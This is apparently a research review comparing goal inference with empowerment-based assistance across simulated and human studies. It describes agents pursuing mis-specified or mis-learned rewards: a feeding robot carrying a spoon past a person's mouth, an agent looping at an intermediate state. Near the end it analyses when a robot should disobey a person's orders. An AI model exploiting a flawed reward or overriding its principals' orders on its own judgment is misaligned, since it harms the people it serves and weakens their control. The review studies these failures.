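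Inference can fail in a similar way when the person is still learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a beginner on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, each starting with a probability of 4 per cent. After watching 181 attempts, a robot that assumed the beginner's behaviour was fixed gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4 per cent. The robot did much better when it took the learning into account, even if it was wrong about some details of how the beginner learned. With one type of learner, it gave the true function a probability of at least 20 per cent under most of the settings it might have assumed.

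A beginner can even reveal more about what they want than an expert. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so their presses reveal nothing. A beginner who gets an apple and then presses the same button again probably likes apples.

Recent work has made inference less dependent on exact assumptions about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from a person who is still learning, under weaker assumptions than noisy rationality. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the demonstrator to be slightly mistaken about the objective, and the learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would. The paper also shows that, within limits, a wrong assumption about how random the person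 is only rescales the learned reward, which doesn't change which behaviour is best. This doesn't apply to the robot in the kitchen, because it was choosing between two goals of fixed value, so the error distorted its confidence instead.

### Wrong beliefs about what the person could have done

A robot can also be wrong about which alternatives the person considered and rejected. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

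Simulated people chose routes through grids containing lava, while a robot had a wrong list of the routes available. The robot typically lost no reward compared with one that had the right list, because its belief usually didn't shift enough to change its plan. When the robot's list and the person's list both included the best route, and one list contained all of the other, the error was as likely to help as to hurt.

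The losses were by far the worst when the robot's list contained a better route that the person didn't have, but lacked some routes that the person did have. The average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's list contained all of the person's routes plus a better one, the average was only 0.23 and the largest 1.6. In one of the bad cases, the person had two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. On the robot's list, this route was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked long routes and lava, when the person disliked both.

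Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of the person's possible choices. If the list includes everything the person could have done, their choice is normally better than at least one other item, so the robot is less likely to learn the opposite of what they want. An assistant that counts options would wrongly include the cheap peanuts that the shopper never saw, but it wouldn't conclude that the shopper enjoys paying more.

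### Missing features and misleading cues

The harm a wrong goal does depends partly on how hard the assistant pursues it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an objective that leaves out some of the things a person cares about. In their example, the designer of a recommender system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. The system's value is the sum of these four quantities. They compete for limited attention, which the example represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100.

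Suppose the four values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. The best possible result is 5 for each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement quality, these can each rise to 7.07 while the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1. The total may come close to 20 before it drops, so the objective could look successful in a short trial.

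Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be much worse than this. Their conditions are, roughly, that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable, and that the features omitted from the objective can fall low enough. Under these conditions, a robot pursuing any fixed objective that omits something the person values will eventually reduce the value to that person below any given level. They also prove that the problem disappears if the robot can hold everything outside its objective constant, because any gain it makes is then a real gain, though they acknowledge that it is hard to hold a large set of unlisted things constant. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the objective as the situation changes. So the result supports adding limits or supervision to a goal more than dropping it.

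Two later papers suggest that strongly pursuing a slightly wrong goal is even more dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a learned reward that gives a little credit for reaching an intermediate state on the way to the goal. Suppose the real goal is worth 100, but it takes 50 steps to get back to the intermediate state and try again. Pursuing the goal then earns about 2 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives 5 for each step spent in the intermediate state, the agent maximizes its learned reward by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

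*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a highly capable agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective with one that knows nothing about the world or what people want. An untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the capable agent does worse than the ignorant one unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and makes the agent useful.

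These results also count against structural proxies. The number of open options is a fixed objective that leaves out most of what people care about, and options are usually a means to something else. An assistant that tried hard enough to maximize a person's options could also keep them at the stepping stone.

An assistant can also learn a goal that fits all its data but fails as soon as the assistant acts on it. Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Each model learned from about 52,000 comparisons that a program labelled using the true reward. The researchers then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

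| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon in front of the person's face. Moving it backwards brought it closer to the mouth, so the model learned to reward moving backwards. When the robot maximised this reward, it carried the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. This robot scored 277 on the learned reward and the successful one scored 124, so more practice would not have corrected the mistake.

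This is a distribution shift that the assistant causes itself. The learned reward was accurate for the situations in the data, but the robot left those situations by looking for ones where the reward was even higher. The threshold in the kitchen example therefore applies to accuracy in the situations the assistant brings about, which a test on more data like the original can badly overestimate. In some of the experiments, a reward model with better test accuracy led to a robot that performed worse. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting data from a wider range of situations and asking people for more comparisons as the robot learns.

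### Goals and biases look the same from outside

Better data would help with misleading cues, but there is a limit to what any amount of behaviour can reveal. Suppose the robot in the kitchen can predict perfectly what the man will do. On weekdays he makes tea. He may like tea and be good at getting what he wants, he may hate tea and always do the opposite of what would please him, or he may have no preference and just follow a routine. All three explanations fit everything he does, so watching him for another year wouldn't help distinguish them.

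Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine their reward function. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. If the robot doesn't know the planner, then whatever it does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

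When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring what a person wants. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra lines of code, so "hates tea and always fails" is about as simple as "likes tea and succeeds". The explanation with no preferences is simpler than a realistic account of someone's wishes and biases. The robot needs what they call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that people usually act in their own interest, and it can't get these from observation alone.

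Some ambiguity remains even if the robot knows that the person acts optimally. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reward function can reproduce an expert's behaviour without being the expert's own. This ambiguity is often harmless. The review also describes a proof that, if the robot sees behaviour in environments that differ enough in how they work, the learned reward can transfer to new environments even when the exact reward remains unknown.

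*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gets information about the planner from tasks where the reward is already known. It collects behaviour on those tasks and learns to infer the reward from it. If we ask the man to make coffee and he opens the tea cupboard, the robot learns something about his mistakes. This still assumes that he makes the same kind of mistakes when he chooses the goal himself.

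Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes it unreasonable to be confident in one explanation of a person's behavior from the behavior alone, but it doesn't show that structural proxies work better than inferring the goal. A robot that took all three explanations of the tea seriously would be unsure what to make and might well set out both drinks. A designer who builds a robot to give the man more options also makes the normative assumption that having more options is good for him.

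### The theorem linking empowerment to reward

In the kitchen example, we simply assumed a value for v. For effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues derive a lower bound on the reward that people can expect, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They believe this is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. The theorem is

√E ≤ (β/e) J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) √E.

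E is the person's effective empowerment while working with the assistant. J is the person's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. The number e is about 2.72, and β measures how reliably the person takes better actions. A higher β means a more rational person here but a more random one in the formula from Milli and colleagues.

If β is 10, the average reward is at least 0.27 when E is 1 nat and at least 0.54 when E is 4 nats. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

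The theorem has four assumptions:

- The person's reward function is random. It divides a fixed total among all the states of the world, and every division is equally likely.
- The person has some chance of reaching every state.
- The horizon is long, which means that γ is close enough to 1.
- The person is noisily rational, given what the assistant does.

The proof starts from the fact that, if every state is reachable, the person's present action has almost no direct effect on where they will be in the distant future. Someone who wants to spend the afternoon in the library will probably be there whether they first turn left or right. So any information the action carries about the distant future must come from what it reveals about the goal. Effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the information that the person's actions carry about their reward function. A noisily rational person's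 actions reveal much about the reward function only if some actions are worth a lot more to them than others, which means there is also much reward to gain.

Suppose the assistant helps one person who has one fixed goal. Their actions can't reveal which goal they have, because there is only one possibility. The information in the middle of the proof is therefore 0, and so is effective empowerment in the long-horizon limit. The theorem then guarantees only that the person's reward is at least 0, which we already knew. With a shorter horizon, effective empowerment can be positive even for one fixed goal, but the theorem no longer applies. Myers and colleagues don't specify how close γ must be to 1, and they used 0.9 in their standard experiments. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* sets γ to 0, so the theorem doesn't cover its assistant.

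We can instead treat the fixed goal as one of many that the person might have had, but then the guarantee only covers the average. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals, each with a reward of 0.5. An assistant that raises nine of these rewards to 0.7 and lowers the tenth to 0.1 increases the average to 0.64, but it leaves a person with the tenth goal worse off. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. They don't want an assistant to get in the way of that decision, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

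Even the average reward may fall when empowerment rises, because the theorem only sets a minimum for it. In the example with a β of 10, the minimum rose from 0.27 to 0.54, but the actual average could have dropped from 0.9 to 0.6. The theorem also doesn't compare empowerment with goal inference. If its assumptions hold, an assistant with a correct model of the person gets an average reward at least as high as any empowerment-based assistant. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the theorem to measure how capable language-model agents are, where an average over many goals is a more natural aim than it is when helping one person.

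The assumption that rewards are spread evenly over all states matters a great deal, because it treats people as equally likely to care about the colour of a wall and about which door is open. When people care about fewer things, an assistant that maximises empowerment can favour options that are irrelevant to them, like the control panel with 1,000 wall colours. In a small case from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a board of seven useless switches gives a person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps but no way to reach any goal. Helping with the person's four possible goals gives only 3.70 bits but puts every goal within reach. Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if the person never touches the switches.

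Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by how well a person could achieve the various goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. So even without a list of goals, empowerment is a useful but imprecise guide to what people can achieve.

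They also prove that no measure can guarantee success if it stays the same when outcomes are swapped between goals. For example, if the buttons in a two-floor lift are wired the wrong way round, a passenger who trusts the labels always arrives at the wrong floor, yet the buttons carry as much information about the destination as before. The theorem from Myers and colleagues excludes this passenger because it assumes people are noisily rational, and such a person would usually press the button that works. Its guarantee therefore depends on much the same assumption about human behaviour that makes goal inference fragile.

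## Do added options beat goal inference in simulated assistance?

In a simulation, the researchers choose the person's goal, so they always know whether the assistant helped. They can also test what happens when the true goal is missing from the assistant's list. Du and colleagues did this in their 2020 grid tests, where empowerment got the person to the goal more reliably than goal inference. An assistant with a correct model of the person can't do worse on average than one that ignores the goal, so the inference in those tests must have been flawed in some way. Later studies used other tasks and rival methods, and some got the opposite result.

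### A person boxed in by blocks

The simulated person wants to reach one square of a grid and moves greedily towards it. Heavy blocks stand in the way, and only the assistant can move them, one free neighbouring square at a time. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one set-up, the person starts at the centre with a block on each side. In the other, the person starts in a corner behind two blocks. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't arrived after 1,000 steps.

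The goal-inferring assistant had a list of candidate goals containing either two squares or every square on the grid. The researchers tested the two-square list with and without the true goal. They also tested an assistant that knew the goal, to show the best possible result.

| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |
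| Two candidates, including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

The step averages leave out failed trials. With a short and correct list, inference always worked, and from the centre it took just over half as many steps as empowerment. When the true goal was missing from the list, inference still succeeded in 55 per cent of trials from the centre, presumably because clearing a path to the wrong square often frees the person to walk to the right one. Inference rarely failed from the corner, where there were only two blocks and the assistant had fewer chances to misplace one.

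The better method from the centre depends on how often the list of candidate goals omits the true one and how long a failure lasts. With two candidates, inference takes 2.23 fewer steps than empowerment when the true goal is listed, but fails in 45 per cent of trials when it isn't. If a failure lasts the full 1,000 steps, inference loses its advantage once the list is wrong in about one trial in 200. If a passer-by moves the block after 20 steps, the list can be wrong in up to 27 per cent of trials before empowerment becomes faster.

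The grid also suits empowerment unusually well. In the published reviews of Du and colleagues' paper, one reviewer pointed out that in both test environments, being able to reach more states directly helps the person reach the goal more often. The reviewer asked about tougher environments with hazards or obstacles. Nothing on the grid can hurt the person, and only the goal square has value, so an assistant risks little by making more squares reachable.

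### Would better inference have freed the person?

In the failed trials, the assistant had put a block on the goal, and the person stood waiting beside it. Du and colleagues explain that the person, while waiting, gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal.

But waiting is also evidence, because someone who wanted a reachable square would walk to it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the goal is under the block. If it is, the person will certainly stand still, and if it isn't, they will stand still one step in ten. After one step of waiting, the probability rises to 34 per cent. After three steps it is 98 per cent, and the assistant should move the block. The simulated person never dawdled, so in this test even one step of waiting should have been nearly conclusive.

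This calculation works whenever the assistant gives the covered square some probability, which it did when every square was a candidate. The goals were also random, so treating all squares alike would have been about right. The 50 per cent failure rate must therefore come from how the assistant interpreted the person's behaviour or how it chose its moves. It's hard to tell which. A reviewer asked exactly how the baseline updated its probabilities, but the main text of the final paper describes the update in a single sentence.

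When the true goal is missing from a list of two, waiting doesn't help in the same way, because the assistant gives the covered square no probability. It would need an extra entry for "none of these". The probability of that entry would rise because neither candidate explains why the person is standing still. The assistant would then have reason to treat the goal as unknown, and clearing space around the person would be sensible. Du and colleagues similarly note that switching to empowerment would resolve these failures, because the person is standing next to a block and moving it away would give them more options. They propose hybrid methods as future work.

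On the project's web page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues explain that empowerment avoids the trap because blocking the person would reduce their empowerment. But a block takes up one square wherever it stands, so an assistant that counts reachable squares has no special reason to keep the goal clear unless the block would close off a passage. The assistant can still recover after covering the goal. Once the person is standing next to the block, the block limits where they can go in the next few steps, so the assistant moves it and uncovers the goal, even though it has no model of that goal. The cruder variance proxy sometimes failed to capture this limit, and its one per cent of failures in the corner came from blocking the goal.

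### More blocks, and a shared kitchen

In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the grid test with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. Myers and colleagues compared their method, which maximises effective empowerment, with Du and colleagues' empowerment and goal-inference methods and a method that infers a reward function. On the easiest grid, the two empowerment methods ended up about equal, though effective empowerment took longer to learn. With five or more blocks, effective empowerment earned clearly more reward than Du and colleagues' empowerment method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The two inference methods also failed on every grid but the easiest.

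On the harder grids, one structural proxy did best and another was worse than no assistance. Both aim to give the person more control and differ mainly in how they estimate that control, so the success or failure of either one is weak evidence about structural proxies as a whole.

Myers and colleagues also tested their assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkwardly shaped kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the role of the person. The assistant moved ingredients and dishes, and received only images of the kitchen as input.

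| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The effective empowerment assistant received no reward for finished dishes, but it beat the random assistant by 21, 40 and 32 per cent.

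The comparison with reward inference is much less informative. That method scored about the same as the random assistant in two kitchens and little more than half the random assistant's score in the third. An assistant that had inferred anything useful about the cook's goal should do better than a random one. Goal ambiguity can hardly explain the low scores, since every cook in Overcooked wants finished dishes and a designer could write that goal in one line.

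A more likely reason is that the baseline's way of recovering rewards magnifies small errors. It uses a learned value function, which estimates all the reward still to come. The reward for one step is roughly the value before the step minus the value after it. If these are 50 and 49, the reward is 1, and a 2 per cent error in the first number could double that reward or reduce it to zero. The experiment therefore shows that effective empowerment can work from images where one particular way of inferring rewards didn't, but not what happens when the cook's wishes are hard to guess.

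One episode shows that increasing the effect of a person's actions and completing the task can call for different behaviour. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was already nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant follows the cook's lead because it maximises the effect of the cook's actions. An assistant designed to get soup made might have topped up the other pot first. A cook with their own plan might prefer the first assistant, though a customer waiting for soup would prefer the second. The cook was a program, so the experiment couldn't show which assistant a real cook would prefer, and Myers and colleagues list the lack of real people among their limitations.

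### Helpers that already know the goal

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran a harder test in 2021, comparing their assistants with helpers that received the same reward as the person, or "leader", and so didn't have to infer anything.

In a foraging game, two agents can eat an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same moment. The researchers trained a pair of agents to do this, then kept one as the leader and replaced the other with a new helper. The new helper was rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice, measured as the entropy of the leader's next action, and not for apples. After training, the leader ate about as many apples with this helper as with one that shared its reward. The leader did far worse with a helper that moved at random or one that sought out varied states.

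Making a leader's next move less predictable can lead a helper to feed it. A leader waiting beside an apple has nothing else to do, so its next action is nearly certain. Once the helper arrives and they eat the apple, the leader can head for any of several others, so its next action is harder to predict. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55 per cent of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19 per cent with a random one.

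The researchers computed the helper's reward directly from the leader's trained behaviour, an advantage that a real assistant would lack. That behaviour was already directed at apples. A leader that stands still beside an apple shows where it wants help, so the reward carried information about the goal even though the helper never estimated it.

The same study also used a game of tag in which three helpers protect a leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers maximised the leader's immediate choice than when they were trained on its own reward. Knowing the goal can't be a handicap in itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the results differed because of how often the helpers got feedback. The leader's reward changed sharply only when a pursuer caught it, whereas its choice changed at every step. If they are right, maximising choice worked better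 because it was easier to learn from, and a reward that gave partial credit for keeping pursuers at a distance might have worked as well, though someone would have to design it.

Neither game included a test of goal inference. Franzmeyer and colleagues left out inverse reinforcement learning because it needs examples of expert behaviour, and an expert leader's behaviour depends on having a good helper, which is what they were trying to create. Recordings of people working alone may be a poor guide to what they'd do with help, but an assistant can also train together with a model of the person, as a later study did with simulated builders.

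### A household where goal inference won

In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result to Du and colleagues. Their helper works in a simulated apartment, where a person does one of five kinds of chore: setting a table, loading the dishwasher, stocking the fridge, preparing a meal or getting snacks. The chores vary in which objects the person needs, how many, and where they should go, for a total of 661 possible goals. The helper has to work out the goal while the person is already doing the chore.

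It does this in three steps:

1. A neural network looks at what has changed in the apartment so far and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each proposal, a planner predicts what the person would do next. If the person does something else, the helper drops that proposal. When none are left, or the predictions run out, the network proposes 20 more.
3. The helper considers every small result that appears in the remaining plans, such as a plate being on the table, and picks the most valuable one.

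The value of a small result is roughly the time it would save the person multiplied by the share of proposals that include it, minus the helper's own effort and a penalty for leaving the apartment more disturbed. Suppose the person needs a plate but could be setting either of two tables. Putting it on the kitchen table would take the helper 8 steps and save the person 20 if that's the right table. With a probability of one half, this is worth 0.5 × 20 − 8 = 2, ignoring the penalty. Handing the plate to the person would save only 15 steps, but it takes the helper 6 and is useful for both tables, so it is worth 15 − 6 = 9, and the helper does that instead.

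Puig and colleagues measured speedup, the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus 1. A helper that knew the goal reached 1.29, so the chores took less than half as long. Their method had the highest speedup of the other helpers. It beat a helper that acted only on the most probable goal, and by a wider margin when the researchers trained the network on 300 examples rather than 6,000. This fits the tea and coffee example, where a robot that took its uncertainty into account did better than one that always acted on its best guess.

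Puig and colleagues found that the method they call "Empowerment" did poorly, and they conclude that effective help requires goal inference. But their baseline was a weak version of the idea. At each step it drew 20 goals uniformly at random, planned how the person would reach each one, and worked on the most common intermediate result. It didn't count the states the person could reach, measure the person's control, or use the person's actions to judge which goals were likely. If "uniformly" means that each of the 661 goals had the same chance, about 95 per cent of the draws were for loading the dishwasher or stocking the fridge, because those two chores account for 630 of the goals. The baseline would then be poor at helping someone set a table.

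The conditions suited goal inference in other ways too. The test apartments were new to the helper, but the five kinds of chore were the same in training and testing, so the network was never tested on an unfamiliar kind of goal. The person could also do every chore alone, so help mattered mostly for speed. Carrying four plates for them saves a lot of walking, while opening a cupboard adds little. Wrong guesses also did fairly little harm, because the helper could put an unwanted fork back.

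The winning method includes a mild preference for reversibility, since it penalizes the helper for disturbing the apartment. Without this penalty, the helper caused 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes and was slightly slower. So goal inference worked better here with a structural proxy as a small addition.

Ten people then took the simulated person's place, over 40 trials. The methods ranked in the same order, and the full method helped people about as much as it had helped the simulated person. But this experiment included only the full method, the helper that followed the most probable goal, and one that followed a random goal, so it doesn't show how people would have fared with the empowerment-style baseline or a better one.

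### Helping to build an unknown house

A longer list of possible goals is supposed to make inference harder. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AssistanceZero*, using a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help a person build a house. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games.

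The assistant uses a neural network to estimate, from everything that has happened so far, the probability of each of ten block types (including air) at each location, rather than going through the plans one by one. The network also predicts the person's next action. The assistant then simulates various sequences of actions and chooses the one that looks best under these predictions. A correct placement or removal scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1, so placing a single block raises the expected score if the assistant is more than 50 per cent sure of it. This threshold is low, and some of the work, like digging out the foundation, requires very little knowledge of the plan.

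In the first test, a program that imitates human play built houses the assistant hadn't seen before. Working alone, the program completed 70.8 per cent of the house with 200 actions. With the assistant, the two completed 79.8 per cent, and the program needed 158 actions. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house.

The researchers had first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same task. That assistant contributed nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost none. Even with several adjustments, it built only 7.2 per cent of the house. Anyone who had compared this version with an option-based helper would have concluded that inferring a plan from so many possibilities is hopeless. The Overcooked result deserves some suspicion for the same reason.

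The choice of model for the simulated person also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared them with several models. A model trained to be approximately noisily rational completed 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while the real people completed 25 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 26 per cent, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant. With this simulated builder, the assistant cut human actions from 245 to 179. Two assistants trained by imitation, as code completion tools and the first stage of chatbots are, cut only four or five actions.

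Real participants then built the same house several times, with different help. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, on a scale starting at 1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, then removed the other extra blocks after the person broke one.

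In Du and colleagues' grid, the person couldn't move blocks, so they couldn't make a correction like that. When the assistant guessed wrong, the person lost their only means of reaching the goal, and the assistant lost most of its evidence about what the goal was. In Minecraft, the person could correct a wrong guess with one action, and the assistant learned something new from the correction.

The task is also easier than the enormous number of plans makes it sound. Houses have walls, roofs and floors, and someone who has seen half a wall can guess the rest. The assistant was tested only on houses, and these came from the same collection as its training houses, so the patterns it had learned roughly matched them.

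Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one that adds options, and it isn't obvious what such an assistant would do. The builder can already place any kind of block and walk to any part of the site, so an assistant that maximised the builder's options would find few obstacles to remove, and most of the house would still need to be built.

### Keeping options open because the goal is uncertain

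An assistant that infers a person's goal can also keep options open. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that sometimes keeps several goals within reach because the person's goal is uncertain. CLIPS does this without being explicitly designed to value options.

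In one test game, a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors that need keys of the same colour. The robot watches the person's moves and hears an instruction, such as a request to unlock the red door. It uses both to estimate how likely the person is to want each gem. Then it chooses the action with the lowest average cost across all the gems, weighted by those probabilities.

In one problem, there are two red doors, and the instruction doesn't make clear which one the person means. The robot unlocks the door that leads to both the blue and the green gem. To see why, suppose the person wants one of these two gems, and take some invented step counts. If the robot opens the shared door, either gem takes 6 more steps to reach. If it opens the other door, the blue gem takes 4 more steps and the green gem 14. When both gems are equally likely, the shared door therefore takes 6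 steps on average and the other door 9. If the blue gem is more than 80 per cent likely, the other door takes fewer steps on average, and the robot chooses it.

CLIPS values a door only for the likely goals behind it, unlike the option-counting robot that opened doors B and C at the start of this report, though its behavior here looks similar. It gives no value to a door that leads to a hundred empty rooms, and it stops keeping the green gem within reach once it's fairly sure the person wants the blue one. The household helper behaves the same way when it hands over a plate without knowing which table the person is setting.

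Using both the instruction and the person's moves, CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 74 per cent, compared with 55 per cent from the instruction alone and 31 per cent from the moves alone. A hundred human raters who saw the same kind of problem gave it 67 per cent. The plans were 26 per cent longer when the robot ignored the moves and 68 per cent longer when it ignored the instruction. Much of the apparent goal ambiguity in other studies may come from missing evidence. In Du and colleagues' study, for example, the person couldn't speak and could hardly move, with blocks on all four sides.

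Some design choices in CLIPS address the errors that make goal inference fragile. It considers 33 levels of randomness in the person's behaviour, from almost random to almost perfect, and learns which one fits instead of assuming a fixed level. In the gem game, it also allows for people who would rather leave more of the work to the robot. It doesn't treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person. An assistant that did might infer from its own inactivity that the person wants something that needs no help.

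CLIPS still depends on its list of possible goals. The true goal was always one of the four gems or, in a second, household setting, one of 6 to 12 tasks, and the robot initially gave each option the same probability. CLIPS goes through every goal on the list, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say won't work for much longer lists. It also chooses actions without considering what they would reveal about the goal, so it never asks which door the person meant, although asking might take less effort than acting on any of its guesses.

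### Goal lists, priors and rival methods

| Study | Possible goals | Did the assistant's assumptions fit? | Rival method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, short list | 2 | Only when the true goal was on the list | Goal inference with few details | Inference faster with the true goal, empowerment more reliable without it |
| Du and colleagues, full list | Every square | The list did, but the inference or planning had a fault | The same | Empowerment more reliable |
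| Myers and colleagues, Overcooked | 1 | Unclear | Reward inference, no better than random | Effective empowerment better |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | 1 in each game | The rival knew the goal | Helpers sharing the leader's reward | About equal in foraging, immediate choice better in tag |
| Puig and colleagues | 661 | Yes, same five chores in training and testing | Most common step among random goals | Inference faster |
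| Laidlaw and colleagues | Over 10⁴⁰⁰ | Yes, houses from the same collection | Imitation, with no option-based method | Inference better than imitation |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 4 to 12 | Yes, the true goal was always on the list | Inference from less evidence, and literal obedience | Inference from words and actions better |

The number of possible goals doesn't predict which method works better. Inference failed half the time on a small grid but worked well with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Du and colleagues concluded from their grid that empowerment helps when the goal set is large or misspecified. The claim about misspecified sets is better supported, because no amount of evidence could have led the assistant to a goal missing from its list. If the list was merely long, the assistant should have been able to find the goal by making better use of the same evidence.

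Whether the prior is correct matters more, but the studies hardly vary it. In all three studies where inference did well, the people in the tests had the kinds of goals the assistant expected. Only Du and colleagues deliberately removed the true goal. Their result matches the theory, but it comes from one small grid with a simulated person.

The kind of help matters too. Structural proxies did best where only the assistant could remove an obstacle the person faced, such as a heavy block or an apple that takes two to eat. Inference did best where the person could do the whole job alone and mainly wanted to share the work. An assistant can remove an obstacle without knowing the person's goal, but it needs some idea of that goal to do part of a job such as setting a table. The gem game is an exception because inference coped well with its locked doors, though the person in that game could also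 say what they needed.

No study in the table compares strong versions of both approaches. Effective empowerment was compared with reward inference that did no better than chance, and the household helper was compared with a method that was empowerment only in name. A fairer test would compare an assistant like CLIPS with one that maximises effective empowerment, on the grid with the boxed-in person. If its list of possible goals included every square, CLIPS should uncover the goal soon after the person stops to wait. If the list lacked the true goal, CLIPS would probably leave the block where it was, unless its designers had given it a way to detect that the list might be wrong.

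## When should an assistant follow orders over its inferred goal?

The boxed-in person on Du and colleagues' grid couldn't tell the assistant that it had put a block on the goal. If people can give orders, an assistant can carry out the latest one without a list of goals that might be wrong. But it will also carry out every order the person gives by mistake. In 2017, Milli and colleagues worked out when a robot that infers preferences from orders does better than one that just obeys them.

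### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

In their model, a person and a robot go through a series of rounds. In each round the robot can take one of several actions, and every action has features, such as how much dust a cleaning program removes. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features:

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

The person knows the weights θ, which express how much each feature matters to them, but the robot knows only the features φ. In each round, the person orders an action. The robot then estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under that estimate, which may not be the one the person ordered. The robot's action in one round doesn't affect the next.

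Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the person gets, on average, because the robot decides for itself:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)].

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of 0. To get a positive one, a robot has to disobey sometimes.

If the robot's model is correct and it acts on its average estimate of the weights, its advantage over always obeying is never negative. When a person always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys. With anyone else, the robot eventually learns the weights and then follows an order only if it is the best one available.

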